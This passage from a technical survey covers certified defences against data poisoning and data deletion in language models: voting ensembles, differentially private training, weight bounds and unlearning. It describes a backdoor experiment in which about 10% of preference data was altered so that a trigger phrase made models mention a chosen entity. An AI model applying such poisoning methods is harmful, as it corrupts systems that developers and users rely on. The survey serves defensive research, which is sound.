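Here $s$ is the number of rivals the attacker has to bring down, $V$ is the lowest vote count among them, and $\Phi$ is the harmful token's count once the attacker has brought those rivals level. In the example, $s=2$, $V=8$ and $\Phi=4$, so $r=4+3=7$. According to their theorem, "Sure" cannot win with fewer than seven changes, but the last row of the table shows it winning with six.

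Their proof describes the right attack, but $\Phi$ wrongly includes the two votes that "Sure" had from the start. The number of changes is the number of votes "Sure" gained, so subtracting those two gives 5, which is a safe bound. Their later calculation for several prompts does subtract the initial votes, so the single-prompt formula looks like a slip.

The error grows with the number of models that already favour the harmful answer. For the vote of 16 to 4, the printed formula gives 10 and would certify nine changes, although seven are enough to reverse the result. Subtracting the four initial votes for the harmful answer gives 6, which certifies five changes, the same number as Deep Partition Aggregation. Anyone assessing a certificate of this kind should ask for the vote counts and recompute the certificate.

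### Five hundred models choosing tools

Ghitu and Wicker first tested the method on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They took 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools, split them into 500 shards of 100 examples, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each. For each request, they counted every other tool as the harmful outcome.

The median radius was 249, just below the maximum of 250. Under the paper's definition of the radius, the guarantee covers one fewer change than the radius, so it covers 248 changes, or about 0.5% of the data. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

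The error in the formula probably matters little here. A tool that received no votes has none to subtract. If the reported radius is the lowest over all the other tools, it can reach 249 only when nearly all 500 models agree.

The models may agree so closely partly because they all start from the same base model and are each fine-tuned on only 100 examples. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, they would agree perfectly and receive the largest possible radius. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from the base model, whose training data the certificate does not cover. The certificate also applies to wrong choices, which made up about a third of the total.

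The comparison with 40% shows that fine-tuning helped, but not how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Measuring that would require the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, which is missing from the comparison. If such a model scored 80%, for example, splitting would have lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would cut the wait to 0.3 seconds but would still take 500 times as much computation. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models share their first 13 layers. This was up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

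### Twenty models trained to be harmless

The second experiment is closer to the proposed requirement. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 shards and trained one model on each shard using direct preference optimisation. Each model trained for 250 steps, so the ensemble used 5,000 steps, the same number as a single model trained for comparison.

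In the validity tests, the harmful text for each prompt was the helpful but unsafe answer in the pair. They gave the models the beginning of that answer and calculated whether $k$ changes could make the ensemble continue it. The percentages below are shares of prompts, and the token counts are averages.

| Guarantee | OLMo 1B, k=1 | OLMo 1B, k=9 | Gemma 2 2B, k=1 | Gemma 2 2B, k=9 | Qwen 1.5 4B, k=1 | Qwen 1.5 4B, k=9 |
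|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change | 94.6% | 45.5% | 86.3% | 9.6% | 91.8% | 22.5% |
| Tokens that cannot change | 6.1 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| First token cannot become the harmful one | 100% | 54.8% | 100% | 26.2% | 100% | 38.6% |
| Tokens before the harmful text can take over | 20.8 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 8.2 | 25.4 | 8.6 |

With 20 shards, a budget of nine requires almost every model to agree, so the low rates in those columns are expected. At a budget of one, the ensemble could guarantee its exact wording for only about six tokens, but could guarantee the absence of the harmful text for more than 20. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the last two rows are too high wherever some models voted for the harmful token. The first two rows do not depend on the formula.

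These figures allow a different set of deletions for each prompt, while the proposed requirement allows only one set for the whole list. Suppose there are three shards and three harmful requests. Models 1 and 2 refuse request A, models 2 and 3 refuse request B, and models 1 and 3 refuse request C. Changing one model can break any one of these refusals, so none can be certified on its own. But changing model 1 breaks only A and C, and the same pattern holds for the other models, so at least one of the three refusals survives a change to any single model.

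Ghitu and Wicker turned this idea into an optimisation problem and applied it to batches of 100 prompts. At a budget of nine, the share of prompts whose first token could not become the harmful one rose to 99.0% for OLMo, 95.5% for Gemma and 92.6% for Qwen. The average harmless stretch rose to between 21 and 23 tokens. The printed version of the problem needs another correction. Its solution is the largest share of prompts that an attacker can break, so the share that survives is one minus that number, but the theorem uses the number itself as the surviving share.

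They also ran an actual attack, in which they altered about 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" made a model mention a chosen company, person or topic. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model and at most 5.8% of the time on an ensemble. An attack of that size reaches every shard, so no certificate covers it. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that voting often does better than the worst case in the proof.

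### Getting a larger budget from the same data

Run-off election counts the votes in two rounds. The first round finds the two most popular tokens, and in the second every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Models that first voted for other tokens now count toward one of these two, which usually widens the gap between them. In Ghitu and Wicker's stability experiment, the run-off raised the share of prompts with a certified first token at $k=9$ from 45.5% to 62.0% for OLMo, from 9.6% to 42.4% for Gemma, and from 22.5% to 53.9% for Qwen. At $k=1$ the share reached 100% for all three. The run-off requires no extra training, so there is little reason to leave it out.

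*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several models. One example then affects several votes, but the ensemble is larger. The method gains from overlap because, if each part trains two neighbouring models, changes in two neighbouring parts affect three models instead of four, and an attacker cannot choose the affected models one by one. Wang and Feizi describe the method's bounds as better than those of Deep Partition Aggregation, but the extra models make the inference problem worse.

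Dropping the assumption that one change can flip a model's vote may bring a larger improvement. In the career-advice experiment by Paulo and colleagues, the behaviour survived the random deletion of 95% of its training examples, which suggests that this assumption is often far too pessimistic. Suppose someone could prove that each of the 16 refusing models in the earlier example needs at least five deletions before it switches. A 10–10 tie would then take at least 30 deletions, so the certificate would cover 29 instead of 5.

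In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many wrong labels it would take to change each model's vote, then used these counts to find the fewest wrong labels that would change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covered 219 changed labels with ten shards and 173 with 1,000. A developer might therefore get a better guarantee by training ten models instead of 1,000.

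The method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues covers only changed labels, not deletions or additions. Their main results are for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that ordinary networks approach as they get wider. Within those limits, they found that one model trained on all the data often had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. Splitting the data may therefore be wasteful when a direct bound on a single model is available.

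Because the requirement is one-sided, a company can also demand more than a simple majority before its chatbot answers. This follows from the same counting argument but is not a published result for chatbots. If answering takes at least 15 votes out of 20, a harmful request with only 4 votes for answering would be answered only if 11 models switched, so the certificate covers ten changes instead of five. But a harmless request with 14 votes for answering would be refused, and one with exactly 15 could lose its answer after a single deletion.

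### Making each answer cheaper

Splitting the data doesn't have to make training slower. When Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller shards, training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. Classification does take longer, even with the narrower networks: the sixteen took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single model took 14.

For text, Ghitu and Wicker tried voting on phrases of five tokens instead of single tokens. In the validity tests, this cut the computation to a fifth and gave similar guarantees. Much longer phrases would bring back the original problem of votes being spread over many slightly different wordings.

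A company could save much more computation by voting only on whether to answer. A model trained on each shard would classify requests, and a single chatbot trained on all the data would answer those that pass. With 500 shards and an answer of 100 tokens, this takes 500 votes instead of 50,000. Ordinary Deep Partition Aggregation then applies, because the vote is between two labels. The certificate would not cover the chatbot's wording, but an alignment property that counts compliance with listed requests depends only on whether the system refuses them. This design is an inference from the classifier results, and its usefulness depends on how accurately a model trained on a small shard can decide which requests to refuse.

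Distillation replaces the ensemble with one model trained to imitate it. In *Defense via Consensus* (2026), Narang, Tajdini and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on data from each source, combined the models' predictions to write new training answers, and trained a fresh model on those answers. One of their rules for combining predictions gives each token the lowest probability that any of the models gave it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A habit learned from only one source therefore gets a low probability.

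In one test, two sources taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each taught it to start them with a different odd word. The distilled model kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers and never used either word. Combining the original models directly kept the joke in 305. In another test, up to three of the four models had learned from bad medical advice, but the distilled model gave bad advice in only 2.5% to 5.0% of its answers.

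Narang and colleagues offer no certificate, and the ensemble's certificate does not automatically carry over to the distilled model. Deleting data can change some of the answers the distilled model learns from, and nothing limits how that model then behaves. Their method also takes its prompts from the source data, so deleting an example removes a prompt as well.

In principle, a distilled model could keep the guarantee if deletions could not change its own training data. The developer would need a fixed list of prompts that nobody can have deleted, and the ensemble would have to certify a full answer to each one. The training data would then be the same after any $k$ deletions, and so would the model, given a fixed seed and identical hardware. Full answers can't be certified yet, because certified wording lasts only about six tokens. One-word labels such as "refuse" are much more realistic,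 so this could work for the request classifier.

### Changes and prompts outside the guarantee

Ghitu and Wicker's alignment certificates do not extend to pretraining data, because every shard starts from the same base model and deleting one pretraining document could in theory change all the votes. Extending the guarantee would require pretraining a separate base model on each shard. To cover the removal of ten documents, the developers of Olmo 3 would need 21 base models, each trained on about 280 billion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion. To cover the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, they would need 501 models, each trained on about 12 billion tokens, which is far too few for a competitive chatbot.

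The alignment experiment listed only one unsafe answer per prompt, so its validity certificates do not cover paraphrases of that answer. Voting on whether to refuse avoids this problem, because every answer is labeled as either a refusal or not, however it is worded.

The system takes a vote on every prompt, so it can calculate a certificate for each new prompt as it arrives, even one that nobody tested, and refuse when the vote is too close. This works even if the prompt contains an attacker's secret trigger. If refusal wins by at least $2k+1$ votes with the trigger present, changing any $k$ training examples could not have changed the decision. A developer can't promise in advance how often the vote will be that clear, so a requirement about a fixed list of requests has to rely on the votes for that list.

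## Certifying a single model with noise or bounds on its weights

A voting system needs dozens or hundreds of models to answer each request. A developer who wants to run only one model can either add noise during training, which hides the effect of any single example, or calculate how far the weights could have moved if the data had been different. Google has used noise to train a language model with a billion parameters, but weight bounds have worked only for much smaller networks.

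### Training with noise

The purpose of the noise is to provide differential privacy. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(\mathcal{D})\in S]+\delta$$

for any two datasets that differ in one example and every set $S$ of possible models. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one example can make an outcome about 10% more likely. With $\varepsilon=2$, it can make it 7.4 times as likely. The second number, $\delta$, is a tiny extra allowance.

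The standard method for neural networks is private gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $b$ examples in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds them up and adds random noise to the total:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\alpha}{b}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i\min\big(1,\tfrac{C}{\|g_i\|}\big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big).$$

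The shortening, called clipping, stops any one example from moving the total by more than $C$, and the noise then hides a shift of that size.

### From one changed example to k

Let $V$ be the set of models that violate the alignment property, and suppose that training on the original data produces one with probability $p$. After one change to the data, the probability is at most $e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta$. A second change multiplies this limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds $\delta$ again, so after $k$ changes

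$$\Pr[M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\in V]\le e^{k\varepsilon}p+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this argument to bound what a poisoner can achieve. Its certificate is the earliest privacy-based one listed in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026). Ma, Zhu and Hsu's theorem covers any bounded score for the attacker's success, and the formula above is the case where a violation scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

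Suppose $\varepsilon=2$, $p=0.1\%$ and $\delta$ is negligible. The limit on the violation probability is about 0.7% after one change, 5.5% after two and 40% after three. For four or more changes, it exceeds 100% and is useless. The sample requirement is a 99% probability of staying within the threshold, so this procedure would qualify only for a budget of one deletion. A budget of 500 would need $\varepsilon\le\ln(10)/500$, or about 0.0046. Keeping $\varepsilon=2$ would need a violation probability of about $10^{-436}$ on the original data.

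These probabilities are over the random choices made in training, mainly the noise and the selection of batches, not over users or requests. A finished model either violates the property or doesn't, and the developer can test it. The bound applies to the next training run, after the deletion, which must use fresh noise. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who knows all the data and the training procedure but not the noise. Someone who studies the old model before choosing what to delete therefore gains nothing beyond the bound. This matches the version of the requirement that calls for a new seed.

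The developer also has to establish $p$. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 violates the property takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would cost $1.3 billion if each cost as much as Olmo 3's post-training, or about $1 million if each cost as much as fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, not counting the extra cost of private training.

The bound is probably pessimistic. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and achieved less than the bound allows, although a better attack might come closer to it.

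### Using the whole privacy curve

Part of the pessimism comes from describing training by a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. The same procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a larger $\delta$ for each smaller $\varepsilon$. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes certificates that use the whole curve of pairs, known as the privacy profile. If $\delta_k(\varepsilon)$ is the curve for $k$ changes, the violation probability is at most $e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta_k(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$, so the developer can use the $\varepsilon$ that gives the lowest limit.

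A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose a procedure adds Gaussian noise once, with just enough noise to satisfy $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=10^{-10}$. If $p$ is again 0.1%, the limits are:

| Changed examples | Limit from the single pair | Limit from the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.8% |
| 4 | None | 3.8% |

Two changes now stay below 1%. A budget of 500 would still need more than 200 times as much noise. The table's numbers are illustrative and come from the Gaussian formula. Real private training has a different curve because it adds noise thousands of times to random batches.

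*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* derives the curve for DP-SGD and treats additions and deletions separately, which gives stronger guarantees than a single bound for any mixture of them. This suits a requirement that sets separate limits on additions and deletions. But the experiments use small image classifiers, and the certificates apply to the most common decision across many random training runs, so they do not certify a single released model.

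### What private training costs

The best measurement of what a differential privacy guarantee requires for a language model comes from VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with one billion parameters and a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2.0$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained it on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, for a total of roughly 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion.

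Private training needs such large batches because the noise does not grow with the batch. With VaultGemma's settings and a billion weights, the noise at each step is roughly 19,000 times as long as the largest gradient one sequence can contribute. That noise would hide the signal from a batch of 1,000 sequences, but a batch of 518,000 can still produce a useful signal.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
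|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) rate it as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. It was then the largest open model pretrained with differential privacy, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. They also found that, for a given amount of computation, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual, which makes private training harder to scale up.

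The published tests do not include refusals, and VaultGemma is a base model without safety post-training. Its guarantee could still be useful for safety, because further processing that does not reuse the private data cannot weaken differential privacy. If a developer post-trained VaultGemma on a separate, fixed set of safety examples, the $k$-change bound would apply to the finished chatbot for deletions from the pretraining data. The voting certificates for language models do not cover those deletions.

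Private training may lose rare lessons first, as Feldman's theory predicts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles about AI products newer than its pretraining data. Without private training, 37.7% of its factual claims were correct. This fell to 33.8% with $\varepsilon=16$, which was not a statistically significant drop, and to 31.6% with $\varepsilon=8$, about the same as before fine-tuning. The model had to see a fact several times to learn it, and it often made up a false claim instead of leaving the fact out.

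A refusal rule taught by only a few examples could fail in the same way, although Ramesh and colleagues did not test refusals. But private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what the model already knew, so refusals that draw on general knowledge of harm may weaken less. Even so, $\varepsilon=8$ is far too weak a guarantee for the simple bound to be useful, since it allows one change to multiply the violation probability by almost 3,000.

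### Protection for a sequence is not protection for a person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences, and it treats each copy of a sequence as a separate example. Google's pipeline splits long documents into several sequences, packs short ones together and includes some documents up to seven times. A page that fills one sequence and appears seven times therefore counts as seven changes, so removing it can multiply the violation probability by $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. One erasure request from someone with a hundred pages online could require hundreds of changes. Sinha and McKenna say that protection for each user would be better where a developer can link data to users. A chatbot company can do this with account numbers.

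Packing causes another problem for deletion. If a developer deletes one document and repacks the rest, later documents may move across sequence boundaries, so one deletion can change many sequences. VaultGemma's guarantee compares training with a sequence to training with that sequence blanked out, so a developer would have to leave a blank where the deleted text was to stay within the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and which Google had built without differential privacy. Any certificate of this kind would need to address both issues.

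Two memorisation tests show how much the counting matters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million training passages, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised text, even when they allowed small differences. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) reports a similar test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and the non-private Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%.

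These results are compatible because most passages in a random sample probably appear only once in the training data, and the guarantee protects those. For a passage that appears five times, the guarantee allows a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so it does not rule out memorising repeated text. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how often it contained each passage. In a separate test, two of their 200 prompts produced contact details that matched real people, but they do not treat this as proof of memorisation.

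For safety, learning from repetition is an advantage, because a private model can still learn to refuse if thousands of examples teach it.

### Private preference training

Researchers have trained larger models privately by protecting less of the data. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply their PrivDPO method to models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The method protects only a person's choice between two answers, not the prompt or the answers.

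The method works because the choice affects only one number in the gradient. Each example pushes the weights along a direction that makes one answer more likely than the other, with a strength $\psi$ between 0 and 1. Reversing the choice changes $\psi$ to $\psi-1$. PrivDPO replaces $\psi$ with a random value:

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}&\text{with probability }\dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\\[2ex]\psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

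With $\varepsilon=2$, training pushes the model towards the preferred answer 88% of the time and away from it 12% of the time, but the average push is exactly $\psi$. The method doesn't need a separate gradient for each example, so it works on large models. Jiang and colleagues report no notable loss of speed or quality.

The $k$-change bound then covers an attacker who reverses $k$ choices. It doesn't cover deletion, because deleting a record also removes its prompt and answers, which PrivDPO does not hide. To avoid revealing the choices, Jiang and colleagues begin with a preparation stage that fine-tunes the model equally on the preferred and rejected answers. In safety data, the rejected answer may be the harmful one, so a developer would need to check that later training fully removes any harmful behavior learned in this stage.

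### Bounding every reachable set of weights

Abstract Gradient Training, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, uses bounds instead of noise. It tracks a lower and an upper bound on each weight during training. These bounds enclose every model that a permitted change to the data could produce. After training, the method checks whether the property holds for all weight settings within the bounds.

Each training step starts by using the current limits on the weights to calculate limits on every example's gradient. The method then works out the lowest and highest average gradient that deletions could cause. Suppose a batch has four examples whose gradients for one weight are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the budget is one deletion. The average is 4. Deleting the largest gradient lowers it to 2, and deleting the smallest raises it to 5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls by between 0.2 and 0.5. The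 general update is

$$\theta_L\leftarrow\theta_L-\alpha\,\Delta_U,\qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-\alpha\,\Delta_L,$$

where $L$ and $U$ mark the lower and upper limits and $\Delta$ is the average gradient.

The gap between the limits grows by $\alpha(\Delta_U-\Delta_L)$ at every step and never shrinks, even when real training would bring the possible models closer together. For example, suppose a single weight starts between −1 and 1 and its gradient equals the weight itself. With a step size of 0.1, real training multiplies the weight by 0.9 at each step, so after 50 steps it lies within about 0.005 of zero. The method treats the weight and its gradient as if they could vary independently, so it subtracts the most negative gradient from the highest weight. Its limits therefore grow by 10% at each step and reach about ±117 after 50 steps.

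Other simplifications also widen the bounds. The method considers each weight separately, so it may treat one example as missing for one weight and a different example as missing for the next. It also allows the full number of deletions in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often needed large batches or few passes through the data, and that bigger networks had weaker guarantees. Choosing among many labels also loosens the bounds, which is a serious problem for chatbots because they choose each token from many options.

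An exact calculation gives much tighter limits but takes far longer. For a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, one of which could have a wrong label, the simple method took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 340. The exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.

The evidence on deletion is limited. Sosnin and colleagues tested it with a simple classifier on 3,000 artificial points that form two crescents on a plane. Deletion gave tighter bounds than the other kinds of change they tried, but they could not certify points near the boundary between the classes. They suggest that a company could certify each prediction as the system makes it, and keep the system running while the number of deletion requests stays within the number the certificate covers.

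Their larger experiments concern poisoned data. On handwritten digits, they calculated certificates against wrong labels in seconds, while a vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours. The vote gave stronger guarantees in every test. On retinal scans, they fine-tuned only the last layer of a small network. The fine-tuned network's guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original's until about 600 of the 3,000 new-class examples in each batch could have wrong labels. The method usually added less computation than one ordinary training run requires.

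Sosnin and colleagues used GPT-2, with its weights fixed, to turn film reviews into lists of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The chatbot request filter described earlier could work the same way, and having only two labels would make its bounds tighter. But Sosnin and colleagues used the film-review bounds to add less noise to private predictions, so a deletion certificate for a request filter is still untested.

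### Smoothing by random deletion

Random deletion can also produce a certificate. The developer repeatedly deletes each example with probability $q$, runs a procedure on what remains and takes the most common result. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. With probability $q^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the procedure then sees the same data as before. The change can therefore alter at most a share $1-q^r$ of the results. A result that occurs more than a share $\tau$ of the time keeps its majority if

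$$\tau-(1-q^r)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log q}\right\rfloor.$$

With $q=0.9$ and $\tau=0.9$, the certificate covers four changes.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses this formula to certify explanations of a model rather than its behaviour. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. They find it by running example inputs through the network, and small changes to the examples can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues rerun the search on random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects consistently. On GPT-2 Small, this gave circuits with up to 80% fewer connections and equal or better accuracy.

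The network's weights stay the same throughout. A certified circuit for refusal would show that the explanation does not depend on a few example prompts, but would guarantee nothing about a model retrained on different data.

The same formula could certify behaviour if training itself were the procedure. With $\tau=0.9$, covering 500 deletions would mean keeping each example with a probability of only about 0.1%. Each model would then learn from about 150 of the 150,000 safety examples, about as many as in a vote with 1,001 shards, so random deletion would not avoid the main drawback of splitting the data.

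### Changes to the data and the request together

Rose and Oprea certify classifiers against both parts of a backdoor attack at once, the changed training data and the trigger in the request. Their method trains on random subsets of the data, adding noise to the examples, the labels and the test input. It uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how much probability distributions differ, to bound how far an attack can shift the results. A decision is certified if the leading label would stay ahead under any shift within that bound.

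The framework sets separate limits on how many examples an attacker changes, how much each example and label changes, and how much the test input changes. This describes an attack more realistically than a single overall limit. But the framework allows only replacements, so it does not directly cover inserting or deleting examples. A developer might work around this by replacing a deleted record with a blank one. Text is harder to handle because there is no sensible way to add a little noise to a word, as there is with a pixel.

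The methods differ most in what their guarantees cover, and the largest models have some of the narrowest guarantees:

| Method | Guarantee | Scale reached | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pretraining (VaultGemma) | Limits the probability of a violation after $k$ sequences change | Language model with 1 billion parameters | Performance about five years behind; very large batches |
| Private preferences (Jiang and colleagues) | Limits the effect of reversed choices, but not of deletions | Language models with up to 32 billion parameters | Preparation stage also trains on rejected answers |
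| Privacy curves (*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*) | The most common decision survives additions, deletions and small changes to the input | Small image classifiers | Many training runs |
| Weight bounds (Sosnin and colleagues) | The property holds after any permitted deletion, with the data order and starting weights fixed | Small networks or final layers; deletion only on artificial data | Usually less than twice the training time; bounds loosen at every step |
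| Random deletion (Anani and colleagues) | An explanation survives changes to its example inputs | GPT-2 Small and image networks | Many repeated searches, but no retraining |
| f-divergences (Rose and Oprea) | A decision survives limited replacements in the data and changes to the input | Classifiers | Many training runs on noisy subsets |

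## Deleting data from a deployed model without losing safe behaviour

The methods described so far prepare for future deletions. When a real request arrives, the company must decide how to handle the model it is already running. Its decision affects how thoroughly the data are removed and whether a certificate about safe behaviour still applies.

| Choice | Work after a request | Removal of the data | Certificate about retrained models |
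|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain everything | A new training run | Exact | Applies |
| Retrain the affected shard | One small model | Exact | Applies if it covers the ensemble |
| Switch off a module | Almost none | Exact, but only for a whole dataset | Developer can test every combination instead |
| Certified unlearning | Short noisy training, then fine-tuning | Close to retraining, with a proof | Gives a weaker bound |
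| Approximate unlearning | A short update | Unproven | Does not apply |
| Filter the outputs | A filter on the answers | None | Not needed, because the model is unchanged |

### Retraining all or part of the system

Full retraining is the simplest option to certify, because the certificate describes exactly this procedure, but it is also the most expensive. By the earlier estimate, a company that collected its deletion requests and repeated Olmo 3's post-training once a month would pay about $5.3 million a year, or $33 million if it also had to repeat pretraining.

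*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which needs less computation than retraining the whole system. Like the voting method of Levine and Feizi, it trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions. It also divides each shard into slices, adds them one at a time during training, and saves the model before each new slice. When someone deletes a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last version saved before that record was added. The resulting system has the same probability distribution as one trained without the record.

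Slicing saves less than sharding. If each stage makes the same number of passes over all the slices added so far, deleting a record from a random slice still means repeating about two thirds of the shard's training on average.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions and lost 19 points of accuracy. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about two points, which is encouraging for chatbots because they also start from a pretrained model.

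Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three requests per shard, because random requests will by then have hit about 95% of the shards. With 20 shards, the company with 50 erasure requests a month would have to retrain 18 or 19 of them each month. With the 1,201 shards suggested earlier, and each user's conversations kept in one shard, it would retrain about 49. That is 4% of the training, or roughly $18,000 a month at Olmo 3's post-training cost, but every decision to answer or refuse would need 1,201 votes.

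SISA is similar enough to the voting method that one ensemble can provide both guarantees, as long as it uses a majority vote and assigns records to shards by a hash. Retraining the affected shard removes the data exactly, and the vote count shows whether a refusal would survive the deletion.

Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the data by who is likely to request deletion. This could strengthen the behavioural guarantee too, although they do not discuss that. In the earlier example of a 16 to 4 vote to refuse, suppose that all the personal records are in five of the 20 shards. Erasure requests could then change at most five votes, so refusal would still win by at least 11 to 9 even if every user asked for erasure.

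### Switching off a module

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model from parts that a developer can remove without retraining. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, so each layer has several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text and then froze it. Each data owner trained one new expert alongside the frozen model, using only their own data. The final model had eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which it used 20 billion for each token.

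Removing an expert removes all the influence of its dataset, because no other part of the model learned from that data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. The design also sacrifices little quality. In a smaller version with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across various tests, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

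Removal may not be exact if the team tunes the router after combining the experts. This tuning uses public text that resembles each private dataset. A classifier trained partly on the private data selects that text, so the tuned router could keep a slight trace of a dataset after its expert is removed. Tuning the router again without the text selected for that dataset would remove the trace.

When deletions remove whole datasets, a developer can test every case, which is infeasible with ordinary training. Seven removable experts give 128 combinations, and running SORRY-Bench's 440 basic requests on all of them takes about 56,000 answers and no training. If the model always picks its most likely token and the judge is deterministic, the result is as good as a certificate for those requests and deletions. This is an inference from the design, since Shi and colleagues did not test refusals.

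The method is much less convenient for removing one person's records. Switching off the Reddit expert to erase one user's posts would also discard everyone else's. The alternative is to retrain that expert, whose original training took 50 billion tokens. The method also doesn't help with records in the public text, because every expert depends on that text.

Safe behaviour mostly comes from post-training, where the FlexOlmo recipe works badly. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) that experts performed much worse after post-training if the layers they shared stayed frozen. Their version, BAR, lets each expert's training change some of the shared layers and then averages the results. A model with experts for mathematics, code and tool use scored 74.9 on safety, and adding a safety expert raised this to 94.0. The original model combined with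 only the safety expert scored 94.6, so deleting the other three experts' data would probably do little harm to refusals.

Switching off a BAR expert does not fully remove the influence of its data, because training the expert also affected the averaged layers and the router. But Morrison and colleagues trained the experts independently, so a developer could average the shared layers again without the deleted expert and retrain the router, which needs only about 5% of the fine-tuning data. That should remove the deleted records' influence exactly, as long as no other expert was trained on them. The team used the same general instruction data to train several experts, so deleting any of it would mean retraining all of those experts.

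### When the new model is not a retrained model

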